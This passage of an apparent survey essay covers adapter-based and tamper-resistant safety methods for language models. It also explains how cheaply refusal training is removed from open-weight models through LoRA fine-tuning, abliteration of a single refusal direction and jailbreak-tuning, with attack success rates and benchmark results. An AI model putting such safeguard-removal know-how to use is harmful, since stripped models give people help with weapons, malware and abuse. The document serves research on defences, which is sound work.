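An adapter that is always on affects every answer, including answers about cooking. *CLEAR* adds a gate, a small network that decides how strongly the adapter should act on each prompt. In the notation used for LoRA earlier, with h for the numbers entering a matrix and h′ for the numbers leaving it, each adapted matrix computes

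h′ = (W + gΔW)h

ΔW is the adapter's change, and g is a number between 0 and 1. At g = 0 the model behaves exactly like the original, and at g = 1 the adapter acts at full strength. The model first reads the prompt with the adapter off, and the gate calculates g from the model's internal activity. The model then uses that g for the whole answer. The gate's training data include harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, since those are the easiest to misjudge.

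On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gated adapter cut the success rate of attacks in the HarmBench test from 32.3% to 0.5% and kept the school mathematics score at 73.5%. But the general knowledge score fell about 3 points, slightly more than with an ordinary adapter, and on the small model Gemma-2-2B, the share of safe prompts that the model refused doubled from 4.8% to 9.6%. The gate is also a single point of failure, because a harmful prompt that it gives a low score goes to the model with almost no adapter applied.

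The gate relies on the base model's ability to recognise unsafe prompts. On Qwen2.5 models, the chance that the gate would score a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one rose from 78% at 0.5 billion parameters to 96% at 7 billion. Gated adapters may therefore improve as their base models do.

### Changing the strength of alignment at run time

In the Apple paper *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) keep the adapter even more separate from the base model. Their adapters run beside the model and use its internal representations, the numbers it produces while processing text, without changing its calculations.

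The team first used such an adapter as a guard, to classify text as safe or unsafe. It had about 25 million parameters and added less than 1% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 at spotting invented claims in summaries. A separate guard of the same size scored 0.61, and a separate 7-billion-parameter guard, which doubles the computation, scored 0.89. The adapter also beat the small separate guard on hate speech (0.98 to 0.92) and unsafe requests (0.93 to 0.90). Reusing the base model's computation evidently gives a small guard much of the performance of a large one.

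For alignment, Krishna and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, which follows instructions but has had no explicit safety training. This makes their experiment the closest of these to Hartford's proposal. Their method lets the operator change how strongly the model is aligned without retraining it.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Here the base model produces one list of scores, z_base, and the adapter reads the base model's internal representations and produces another, z_adapter. The system then blends them:

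probabilities = softmax[λ z_base + (1 − λ) z_adapter]

The operator sets λ between 0, where the adapter alone determines each token, and 1, where the base model alone does. The system adds each token to the text, then repeats the process for the next one.

Suppose someone asks for help with a fraud, and the answer can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model scores these words 3 and 1, while the adapter scores them 0 and 4. With λ = 1, only the base model's scores count, and the answer begins with "Sure" about 88% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the blended scores are 1.5 and 2.5, and the answer begins with "Sorry" about 73% of the time. With λ = 0, only the adapter's scores count, and that rises to about 98%.

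Krishna and colleagues measured safety with StrongREJECT, a test that scores how fully and convincingly a model answers forbidden requests, so a lower score is safer. An ordinary LoRA adapter reduced Zephyr's StrongREJECT score by 93% and kept 90% of its conversation score. Their smallest adapters did much worse when always on. One reduced the StrongREJECT score by only 45% at its best setting, and quality fell quickly when the team increased its strength beyond that.

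The method became competitive when the guard controlled λ. When the guard classifies a prompt as safe, λ is 1 and the base model answers alone. Otherwise, the alignment adapter takes over. This reduced the StrongREJECT score by 93%, kept 98% of the conversation score, and required less than 2% extra computation.

Some of that 93% reduction may come from poor writing rather than safer behaviour. The best result came from using the adapter alone on prompts flagged as unsafe, a setting in which its text was poor, and StrongREJECT gives any useless answer a low score. Another version, which copies the last two layers of the base model and trains the copies, produces better text, so its result is probably a fairer measure of the method. With the guard in control, it reduced the StrongREJECT score by 83%, with no visible loss in conversation quality and less than 8% extra computing.

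### Who sets the strength

The company that runs the model, a business that builds on it, or the end user can adjust a dial like this. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues want end users to have it, and compare it to the "temperature" setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. Their design trains one extra layer at the bottom of the model and blends two sets of scores in the same way, but their λ is reversed, so 0 gives the original model and 1 gives the aligned one.

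Users can also set the preference dial above 1. On Arena-Hard, a test of which answers people prefer, Llama-3.1-8B won 3.6% of comparisons at 0, 24.4% at 1 and 34.3% at 2. Higher settings did not always help. In a conversation test, the score for Qwen2.5-7B's second replies dropped from 7.53 at 0.5 to 5.58 at 2. These tests measure how much people like the answers, so they are evidence that the dial works for preferences, but they don't show whether it would also control refusals of dangerous requests.

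A single number is also a crude way to express what someone wants. A crime novelist, for example, may want more violence but no other changes. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) instead train one model to follow a "safety config", a plain-language description of what is allowed, included in the instructions that the model reads before the user's message.

One of their configs, for a games company, permits slurs, threats and graphic fights, including blood and dead bodies, but not severed limbs. Another, for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, rules out alcohol. When asked for a story about a character who opens a bar, the trained model wrote about a place that serves juice, coffee and tea. A chat model without this training, given the config and five worked examples, wrote about beer and wine. Adding such examples to GPT-4o-mini's instructions made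 it follow the configs slightly less well, so following a chosen config seems to need training and not just a longer prompt.

In Zhang and colleagues' design, only an authorised person, such as a safety expert at the games company, can submit a config. The model's provider reviews it, changes it where necessary, and returns a version of the service with the config built in. Ordinary users get only that version, because a malicious user with direct access to the adjustable model could give it a config that permits anything.

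### A fixed floor with choices above it

This arrangement suggests a compromise between one alignment for everyone and none. The provider sets a minimum that no user can lower, and users choose freely above it. Kirk and colleagues propose a similar public policy framework in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), with three tiers of restrictions and requirements for models that learn from individual feedback. They expected demand for such models to grow and wanted rules in place first.

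The earlier distinction between harm to others and disagreement over values suggests where the floor could go. Help with weapons would be below it, and alcohol, religion, swearing and fictional violence would be above it. Hartford's interest groups would get most of what he wanted for them, but the owner of a computer wouldn't have final control, and somebody would still have to decide exactly where the floor goes.

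A provider also needs to test the floor differently from the choices above it. Zhang and colleagues rate the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, then multiply it by +1 if the answer follows the config and −1 if it breaks it. A refusal scores 0. Over 100 prompts, a model that gives 99 fully helpful, permitted answers and one fully helpful, forbidden answer totals 98, the same as a model that gives 98 fully helpful, permitted answers and refuses twice. The two may be equally good for a games company, but they clearly aren't if the forbidden answer helps someone make a weapon. A floor therefore needs a test that looks for the worst answer rather than the average one.

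On a hosted service, the provider can enforce minimum safety standards by reviewing configurations, keeping an adapter always on, or running a separate classifier that applies a written policy.

### When the user has the weights

The safety scores for adapters all come from models with the adapter attached. They are useful evidence about a hosted chatbot, or about a user who wants the protection, but no evidence about someone who downloads the weights to misuse them and never loads the adapter. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HarmBench attacks succeed 32.3% of the time without the adapter, compared with 0.5% with it. That model also had its own safety training, which a model built to Hartford's plan would lack.

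*CLEAR* includes a tougher test than most, in which the attacker makes small changes to the model's internal activity. Attacks on its adapter succeeded 0% to 18.4% of the time, depending on where the attacker made the changes, compared with 31% to 54% for an ordinary adapter. The test did not include attacks that remove the adapter.

A developer can merge an ordinary LoRA adapter into the model's weights before release, but can't merge a gated adapter because its effect has to change from prompt to prompt. The designs that did most to limit the safety tax are gated, so they must stay detachable.

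For open-weight models, then, the minimum safety behavior has to be built into the base model's weights, with adapters used only for choices beyond that minimum. This still assumes that the adapters people add don't accidentally weaken that behavior and that nobody can cheaply train it away.

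## Removing safety training from Llama and later open-weight models

Removing safety training from an open-weight model turned out to be cheap. Meta invested heavily in the safety of Llama 2-Chat, whose 70-billion-parameter version was the most capable open-weight model when it came out in 2023. Later that year, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported undoing the safety training for less than $200 with a single graphics processor. The researchers used a LoRA adapter, the same kind of small file that can add safety behaviour to a model.

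On a standard list of 520 harmful instructions, the modified model refused five. The team also wrote 783 questions of its own in seven categories of misuse, such as hacking. The original model refused 744, or 95%, and the modified one refused five. The modified model also answered roughly nine in ten of another 103 questions about copyright, which the team's training had not covered. Its scores on two tests of general ability each rose by a point, so the removal did no damage that those tests could measure.

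A refusal rate doesn't measure how useful a model's answers are. In one published sample, the model wrote a newspaper article claiming that smoking is harmless and cited an invented study by a "Dr. John Smith". Propaganda can still work with invented evidence, but invented details would ruin a set of technical instructions. The original model's refusals were also less reliable than the 95% figure suggests. With a simple trick in the prompt, it refused only 35% to 55% of the standard list.

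Lermen and colleagues thought the models of the time posed a limited risk of misuse and worried more about later ones. They withheld the modified weights, the training data and the exact method, but this didn't delay others for long. By 2024 Palisade Research, where two of the three researchers worked, put the cost of removing safety training from Meta's Llama 3 at a few dollars or less. In 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to its report in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

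### Why so little work undoes so much

AI companies have spent millions of dollars on safeguards that someone can remove for a few dollars. The usual explanation is that safety training suppresses abilities without deleting them. A model that refuses to write a phishing email still has the ability to write one, because it learned how in pretraining.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA* (2023). Under this hypothesis, a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style of answer to use with people. Their main evidence was a 65-billion-parameter model that became a good assistant after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples.

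The general hypothesis is hard to test because an aligned model that fails at a mathematics problem may lack the knowledge, or may have it but set out its reasoning badly. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, avoid this problem by considering only safety. They start with a model that can already carry out a harmful request, so knowledge is not in question. Safety training then only has to teach the model to make a yes-or-no decision about refusing and to use a few stock phrases when it refuses. A network could plausibly store both in a small space.

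To find out how small, they disabled different groups of units in two chat models and measured the effects on safety and ability. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, disabling 1.4% of the units raised the average attack success rate from 15.5% to 86.5%, while the average score on six tests of ordinary ability fell only from 61.2% to 57.6%. The effect also depended on which units they disabled. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, they disabled 14.8% of the units, choosing ones that seemed to matter for neither safety nor ability, and the attack success rate rose by less than five percentage points.

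Jain, Kirk and colleagues found something similar for fine-tuning in general, in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They worked mainly with small models and artificial tasks, where they could check what a model was computing, and fine-tuned the models until an ability seemed to have gone. Usually the ability was still there under a "wrapper", a thin layer of new processing that changed how the model used it. A little more training brought it back far faster than a model could have learned it from scratch. If safety training also adds a wrapper, people can remove refusals by removing the wrapper, without teaching the model anything dangerous. Findings from toy models may not hold for a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, but the low cost of removing Llama 2-Chat's refusals and its unchanged test scores are what we would expect if they do.

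### The first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues compared aligned models with their pretrained versions in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), and found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of answers to harmful requests. Those tokens affect the rest of the answer because a model chooses each word based on the words before it. Li and Kim found that some openings led an aligned model to give unsafe answers, and others led an unaligned model to give safe ones.

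A little arithmetic shows why this makes the safeguard fragile. Let p be the chance that a reply opens as a refusal, a the chance that such a reply stays a refusal to the end, and b the chance that the model stops and refuses after it has begun to help. Then

P(refusal) = pa + (1 − p)b

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 0.99 and b is 0.05, so the model nearly always continues as it began. If p is 0.98, it refuses about 97% of the time. If p falls to 0.02 while a and b stay the same, it refuses about 7% of the time. Changing one early decision can therefore remove most refusals. One possible repair is to raise b by teaching the model to change course partway through a reply. Li and Kim similarly propose that a model should reconsider at every step whether to refuse.

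### Few directions, and abliteration

The success of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-1 safety adapter suggested that refusal takes up few directions in a model's weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found in each a single direction of internal activity that governed refusal. Suppressing it made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

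Abliteration applies this finding by permanently editing the weights so that the model can no longer express its tendency to refuse. It involves no retraining, which made it easy to automate. NPR reports that Weidmann's software needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job used to require a senior data scientist.

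### How far "superficial" goes

The evidence fits refusals well but doesn't fully justify the word "superficial". Li and Kim compared aligned and unaligned models layer by layer and found that the preference for refusing appears from the earliest layers onwards, so it isn't confined to the last few. They describe their measurements as "necessary but not enough" to establish the hypothesis. The idea that a single direction controls refusal also looks like a simplification. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), found several independent directions that can each control it.

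More importantly, these experiments don't show that alignment has to be shallow, because they tested only safety training added late, as developers have usually done. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, part of the effect of the added pretraining documents survived post-training. This is only a hint that behaviour learned early is harder to change, since ordinary post-training is a much gentler test than a deliberate attack.

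The hypothesis also barely covers behaviors other than refusal, such as R1's stock statements about Taiwan. It is still unknown whether honesty or restraint could be removed as easily as refusals. For models that act on people's behalf, that question may matter more than the one about refusals.

### How many modified models there are

NPR reports that Hugging Face has 6,000 or more abliterated models, about ten times as many as in 2024, and that these now outnumber the models there whose safeguards people removed by other methods.

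Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used his software to make more than 3,500 models, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

The most careful count is in Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). He searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions that suggest missing safeguards, and by 9 September 2025 had found 8,608 repositories (pages of files, usually for one model each). Roughly a tenth had no download figure. The rest had about 43.1 million recorded downloads, or around 5,500 each. Weidmann's figures work out to about 3,700 per model, so their size is at least plausible.

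The figure of 8,608 is hard to interpret. The search terms included "roleplay", which matches models made for interactive fiction as well as models made to answer anything. Many repositories hold compressed copies of a model that someone else altered, and one account hosts 1,593 of these repositories. The number of downloads also differs from the number of users, since someone who rents a new machine every day downloads the same file every day.

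Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the modified models and five ordinary ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the ordinary models with 19.2%. An AI judge marked the answers, and it agreed with his own verdict on compliance for 99.7% of a sample of 300. Larger models were not consistently more compliant, and some with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. The most common size in the whole collection was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card.

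The test counts several kinds of prompt as "unsafe." Compliance with harmful instructions, such as requests for phishing scripts, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Other prompts asked for material that breaks Chinese rules on social stability, and many readers outside China would not want a model to refuse these. Compliance rose least on prompts about bias and stereotypes. Sokhansanj suggests that the people who modify models may not be trying to permit bias, which fits the idea that they train away particular refusals rather than everything a developer taught.

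Safety training may be harder to remove from some models than from others. Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5% of the modified models before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj takes this as a sign that Phi's safeguards are more deeply embedded. That may be right, but people may simply have preferred Alibaba's Qwen models, whose share rose from 16.6% to 32.1% over the same period.

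### Abliteration.ai

People who wanted a model without refusals used to mostly have to run it themselves. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Abliteration.ai has since launched a service offering models without refusals. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, the company runs modified versions of open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, and customers use them through a web browser or connect their own software.

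The company targets cybersecurity work that other models refuse, including offensive operations and tests of AI agents. Its co-founder, identified only as Devon, says that defenders need to model what bad actors do and to "move as fast as possible". Customers can set up a moderation layer with their own rules. The company says it is working to prevent violence, but it had no robust identity checks at the time of the report.

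Abliteration.ai's service is close to Hartford's composable alignment. It offers a model with its refusals removed, and each customer adds a policy. Hartford wanted the added part to be an adapter, whereas Abliteration.ai uses a layer of moderation around the model. This is a rather odd use of hosting, because a host can practically enforce fixed limits and let customers choose their own policies within them. Abliteration.ai launched with the customer policies and is still building the fixed limits.

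Some security firms told TechCrunch that abliterated models are valuable for simulating attacks, while others said they would rather fine-tune an existing model. The AI safety expert Andrew Yoon compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 report from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, recommends extending legal obligations to companies that run models for others. That seems sensible for companies that run abliterated models, since they are among the few who can still see what users ask.

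### Harm and legitimate use

Testers can easily show that modified models will produce harmful material. Those from the Financial Times and Alice got answers about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, and members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026. Such demonstrations establish that a model complies, but not that the answers would work, that a user couldn't have found them elsewhere, or that anyone has acted on them.

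Evidence of actual use is weaker. NPR's anecdotes are mostly things people wrote online about themselves or each other, including posts from several X accounts that said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. Neither NPR nor the Financial Times describes a completed attack or an identified victim that anyone has traced to a model with its refusals removed.

The strongest evidence concerns cybercrime. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) links uncensored models to criminal services built on them and reports that malicious use is growing. It also says that researchers understand little about these models, partly because they are hard to find at scale. Sokhansanj mentions a research demonstration in which a team developed ransomware by starting with an uncensored model and finishing with a more capable one that still had its safeguards. The demonstration is therefore evidence against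 the safeguarded model as well as the uncensored one.

The lack of known victims is only slightly reassuring. Abliterated models run on private computers without an internet connection, so investigators may never learn that a criminal used one. On the other hand, NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with their guardrails in place to plan mass violence and to make sexual deepfakes of children. If someone committed a crime with an abliterated model, that would therefore not show that abliteration enabled the crime. Showing that would require comparing the help the criminal got with what an ordinary model or a search engine could have provided, and nobody has that comparison.

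Evidence about good uses is not much better. Schwartz mentions catching bad actors and cybersecurity research, and the counterterrorism researcher Samuel Hunter says police could use a modified model to simulate possible attacks. These uses are credible, but they are mostly things professionals could do, and no one has counted how many of the 43 million downloads were for them. Judging by the "roleplay" tag and the accounts on X, a good share of the demand is probably for fiction and sex. Much of that is lawful, and it is roughly what Hartford said people wanted in 2023.

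### If it comes off anyway, why build it in?

Some people conclude from this that developers shouldn't bother with safety training for open-weight models. They argue that if anyone can remove it for a few dollars, it inconveniences honest users and makes the model somewhat less capable without stopping the people it is meant to stop.

The part about determined attackers is right, and it is worse than the price of a removal suggests, because attackers don't each have to pay it. One person can strip a model and upload the result for everyone else. The average cost to a user is then

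F/n + s

F is the one-off cost of the removal, n is the number of people who share the result, and s is what each of them spends on finding, downloading and running it. If F is $200 and there are 10,000 users, F/n is two cents. At Llama 3 prices, F/n is a small fraction of a cent. Making removal ten times as expensive would hardly affect anyone except the person who does it first.

A hosting platform has some influence over the remaining variable, s. The five busiest accounts in Sokhansanj's data supplied 60.6% of recorded downloads, and the top 20 supplied 85.8%, so Hugging Face could make modified models noticeably harder to find by acting against a couple of dozen accounts. New accounts would appear, and Weidmann has told NPR that he is preparing in case platforms take these models down, but some casual users would still give up. For someone who already runs open-weight models at home,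 though, s is close to zero, because a modified model works in the same software as any other.

So friction provides weak protection once a model is popular enough for somebody to strip out its safety training, and for a major release that can take an afternoon. The case for building safety in depends mostly on the many people who never look for a modified version. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an unmodified chat model from Alibaba, had 38.4 million downloads when Sokhansanj collected his data, nearly as many as all 8,608 modified repositories combined. A school or shop that builds a chatbot on an unmodified model gets its refusals without doing anything, and so do the chatbot's users. Someone who asks about a weapon while upset may well not have the patience to install a different model. Businesses that fine-tune the model are less well protected, because they can weaken its refusals by accident.

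A safety adapter could protect the same people if it was on by default. The value of defaults is a reason to make the default download safe, which a developer could do by merging an adapter into the model. It is a much weaker reason to prefer one training method over another. But if the adapter stays a separate file, everyone who copies, compresses or builds on the model has to remember to include it, and some won't, whereas safeguards in the main weights stay on without that step.

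Whether a developer should publish an official unaligned version alongside the safe one is a harder question. When copies with the safety training removed are already easy to download, an official version adds less danger than it seems to. Users wouldn't have to rely on an anonymous uploader, and it would probably work better than a stripped copy, since the modified models in Sokhansanj's test still refused about a fifth of the unsafe prompts. These advantages would help researchers, but they would equally help everyone else who downloads the model, and the developer couldn't withdraw it after release.

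The removal results are more relevant to whether a model should be released at all. Lermen and colleagues urged developers to evaluate what a model can do once fine-tuned for misuse before deciding to publish its weights, and the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point now asks for models to be tested for resistance to abliteration. The Center considers guardrails "probably removable for all open-weight models", which would make a dangerous release impossible to undo. Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is a "known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its own open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. A person close to Meta said the company withholds versions it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

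Ordinary refusal training shouldn't count as one of those mitigations. If a model could give serious help with a biological weapon once its refusals are gone, the developer should assume that somebody will remove them within days of the release. A safeguard is relevant to the decision to release a model only if it survives an attacker who has the weights. Researchers have tried to build such safeguards.

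## Training weights to resist tampering: TAR and TamperBench

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity in a way that weakens its safeguards, on purpose or by accident. A safeguard resists tampering if it survives such changes while the model stays useful. The definition has to include usefulness because otherwise a developer could make a model resistant by overwriting its weights with random numbers.

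Ordinary safety training aims at good behaviour in the model as released. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model to behave safely even after an attacker has tampered with its weights. TAR is meant for attackers who have the weights but won't use a large fraction of the compute that pretraining took. Every defence of this kind has that limit, because anyone with that much compute could train their own model without safeguards.

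### How TAR works

The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. They then copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker might. They measure how unsafe the copy has become, adjust the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage, and discard the copy. Tamirisa and colleagues ran this loop 750 times for the safeguard against dangerous knowledge and 100 times for the refusal safeguard.

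The training searches for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the copy's weights after a simulated attack, and E is an average over different attacks. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is high when the attacked copy is unsafe. L_retain is high when the model has become less useful, and the two λs set how much each term counts. The usefulness term is

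L_retain(θ) = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

L_LM measures how badly the model predicts a piece of ordinary, harmless text x. The rest penalises differences between the model's internal representations of that text, h_θ(x), and those of θ₀, the model before the loop began.

Deciding which way to move θ is hard because the attack is itself a long calculation that starts from θ, and tracing each weight's influence through all of it may not be feasible. As a shortcut, TAR writes attack(θ) as θ + δ, where δ is the total change the attack made, and treats δ as fixed. Suppose a model has a single weight of 2 and the attack moves it to 5, so δ is 3. If the attacked copy would be safer with a weight slightly above 5, the developer moves the original slightly above 2. This helps only if the next attack also adds about 3.

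The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding high entropy than by maximizing the attacker's error. High entropy means that the attacked copy spreads its predictions evenly over many possible next words. With this loss, the simulated attack eventually failed along its whole length. When they instead maximized the attacker's error, it rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again, so an attacker only had to keep training. For refusals, they used a loss that rewards the attacked copy for preferring a safe answer to a harmful one.

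### TAR's own results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the knowledge version on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge but not hazardous itself. Random guessing would score 25%. The general knowledge scores were measured before any attack.

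| Subject | No defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best rival after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR kept most of its effect under attack, while the competing methods lost most of theirs. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average, which would affect every honest user.

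Refusals are closer to what most people mean by alignment, and TAR did much worse at preserving them. After tampering, 63.9% of HarmBench attacks succeeded against the TAR model (61.7% in another passage of the paper), compared with 72.5% against the ordinary Llama model. This small gain came with a drop in the conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR's protection was also inconsistent against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, and against some attacks unlike those simulated in training. Tamirisa and colleagues expected that adding the missing attacks to the training would fix this.

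### Circuit breaking

A different approach interferes with the model's processing when it starts to produce something harmful. In circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and trains LoRA adapters on another copy. The training data contain harmful text, x_s, and ordinary text, x_r. At each step the adapters change to reduce

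c_s max(0, cos(r(x_s), r′(x_s))) + c_r ‖r(x_r) − r′(x_r)‖

Here r is the original model's internal representation of a text, and r′ is the adapted model's. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the adapted model's representation of harmful text away from the original until the two are at right angles. The second term keeps the representation of ordinary text close to the original. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and gradually moves to an equal split.

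A circuit-broken model tends to break off or produce nonsense when a prompt tricks it into beginning a harmful answer. Across ten tests, most of them attacks through the prompt or the model's internal activity, the average success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the conversation score barely moved, from 8.05 to 8.00. None of those attacks changed the weights. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken Llama model on harmful material, 84.8% of attacks succeeded, more than on the ordinary version. Developers can evidently infer very little about a model's resistance to tampering from its resistance to clever prompts.

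Although circuit breaking is meant as a built-in safeguard, it consists of LoRA adapters, so the developer of an open-weight model has to merge them into the weights before release.

### TamperBench

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering, and most tested their defence against attacks they chose themselves. Casper and colleagues noted in their review that papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred steps. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built TamperBench to test models and defences against the same attacks.

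They tested 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of these were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already hardened, including the released TAR model and one with circuit breakers. The nine kinds of tampering fall into three groups:

- Six fine-tune the model on harmful material. They include full fine-tuning, LoRA, training in a second language, and three forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which teaches a model to give in to a particular style of prompt.
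- Two fine-tune it on harmless text, one with LoRA and one without, to imitate a business that adapts a model and weakens its safeguards by accident.
- One alters the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights alone.

An attack can fail simply because the attacker chose poor training settings. For each pair of a model and a kind of tampering, Hossain and colleagues therefore ran an automated search of 40 trials, except for the attack on internal activity, which was too expensive to repeat. They kept only the trials in which the model lost at most 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test with ten options per question, and reported the most harmful one that remained. With SR for the StrongREJECT score, U for the MMLU-Pro score and θ′ for the tampered weights, a model's worst case is

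SR_max = max SR(θ′), subject to U(θ′) ≥ 0.9 U(θ)

The limit on lost ability excludes models that comply with every request but can't do much. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Reporting the maximum is also right, since an attacker needs only one trial to succeed.

All 21 models failed, with worst-case scores above 0.74 on a scale where 1 is the most harmful. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker gains little from a more sophisticated method and almost nothing from changing all the weights instead of training an adapter.

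Harmless training also weakened safeguards. After it, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35, far below the 0.85 it averaged after malicious tampering, but high enough to concern a company that never meant to change the model's refusals. The search again picked the most harmful of 40 trials, so a typical company's model would probably score lower.

### What the defences bought

The released TAR model did best of the five hardened versions, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended Llama model's 0.88. But before any tampering, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of this gap was a failure to follow instructions, since 22% of the TAR model's answers didn't give the letter the test asked for. When Hossain and colleagues had another model judge the content of the answers instead, the score rose to 0.24, still far below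 the undefended model's.

A damaged model can look safer than it is because it writes worse answers. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84 (lower is safer), though the two refused about equally often. The smaller model's answers were just worse. Worse answers don't explain all of TAR's advantage, since the tampered TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The size of the advantage also depends on which scorer is used. A second automatic scorer found a much wider gap, giving the TAR model an average of 0.41 across the malicious attacks and the undefended model 0.76.

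Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models. TAR lowered the average score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two. Four of the others stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, slightly worse than guessing, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harm. (In CTRL's case the defence may not be to blame, because ordinary training on the same kind of data did similar damage.)

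Some defences did work against a weaker attack. The team designed this one to be shorter, with only a small share of harmful examples, and tuned two of the defences against it. One of them, Booster, lowered the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, the same tuned models all scored 0.82 or more.

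TamperBench's full set of tests covers models only up to about 8 billion parameters, although early trials on larger models were no more encouraging. After a LoRA attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter relative. TamperBench also covers only defences that try to preserve refusals, not those that keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also found TAR vulnerable, along with SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

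### Pretrained and post-trained models after tampering

The evidence that post-training makes a model harder to misuse is weak and inconsistent. If post-training had this effect, developers would have a reason to publish only the post-trained version. Post-trained Qwen3 models resisted tampering slightly better than their pretrained versions at every size tested. At 4 billion parameters, the average score after malicious tampering was 0.76 for the post-trained model and 0.84 for the pretrained one, where lower is better. The worst-case scores were 0.85 and 0.89.

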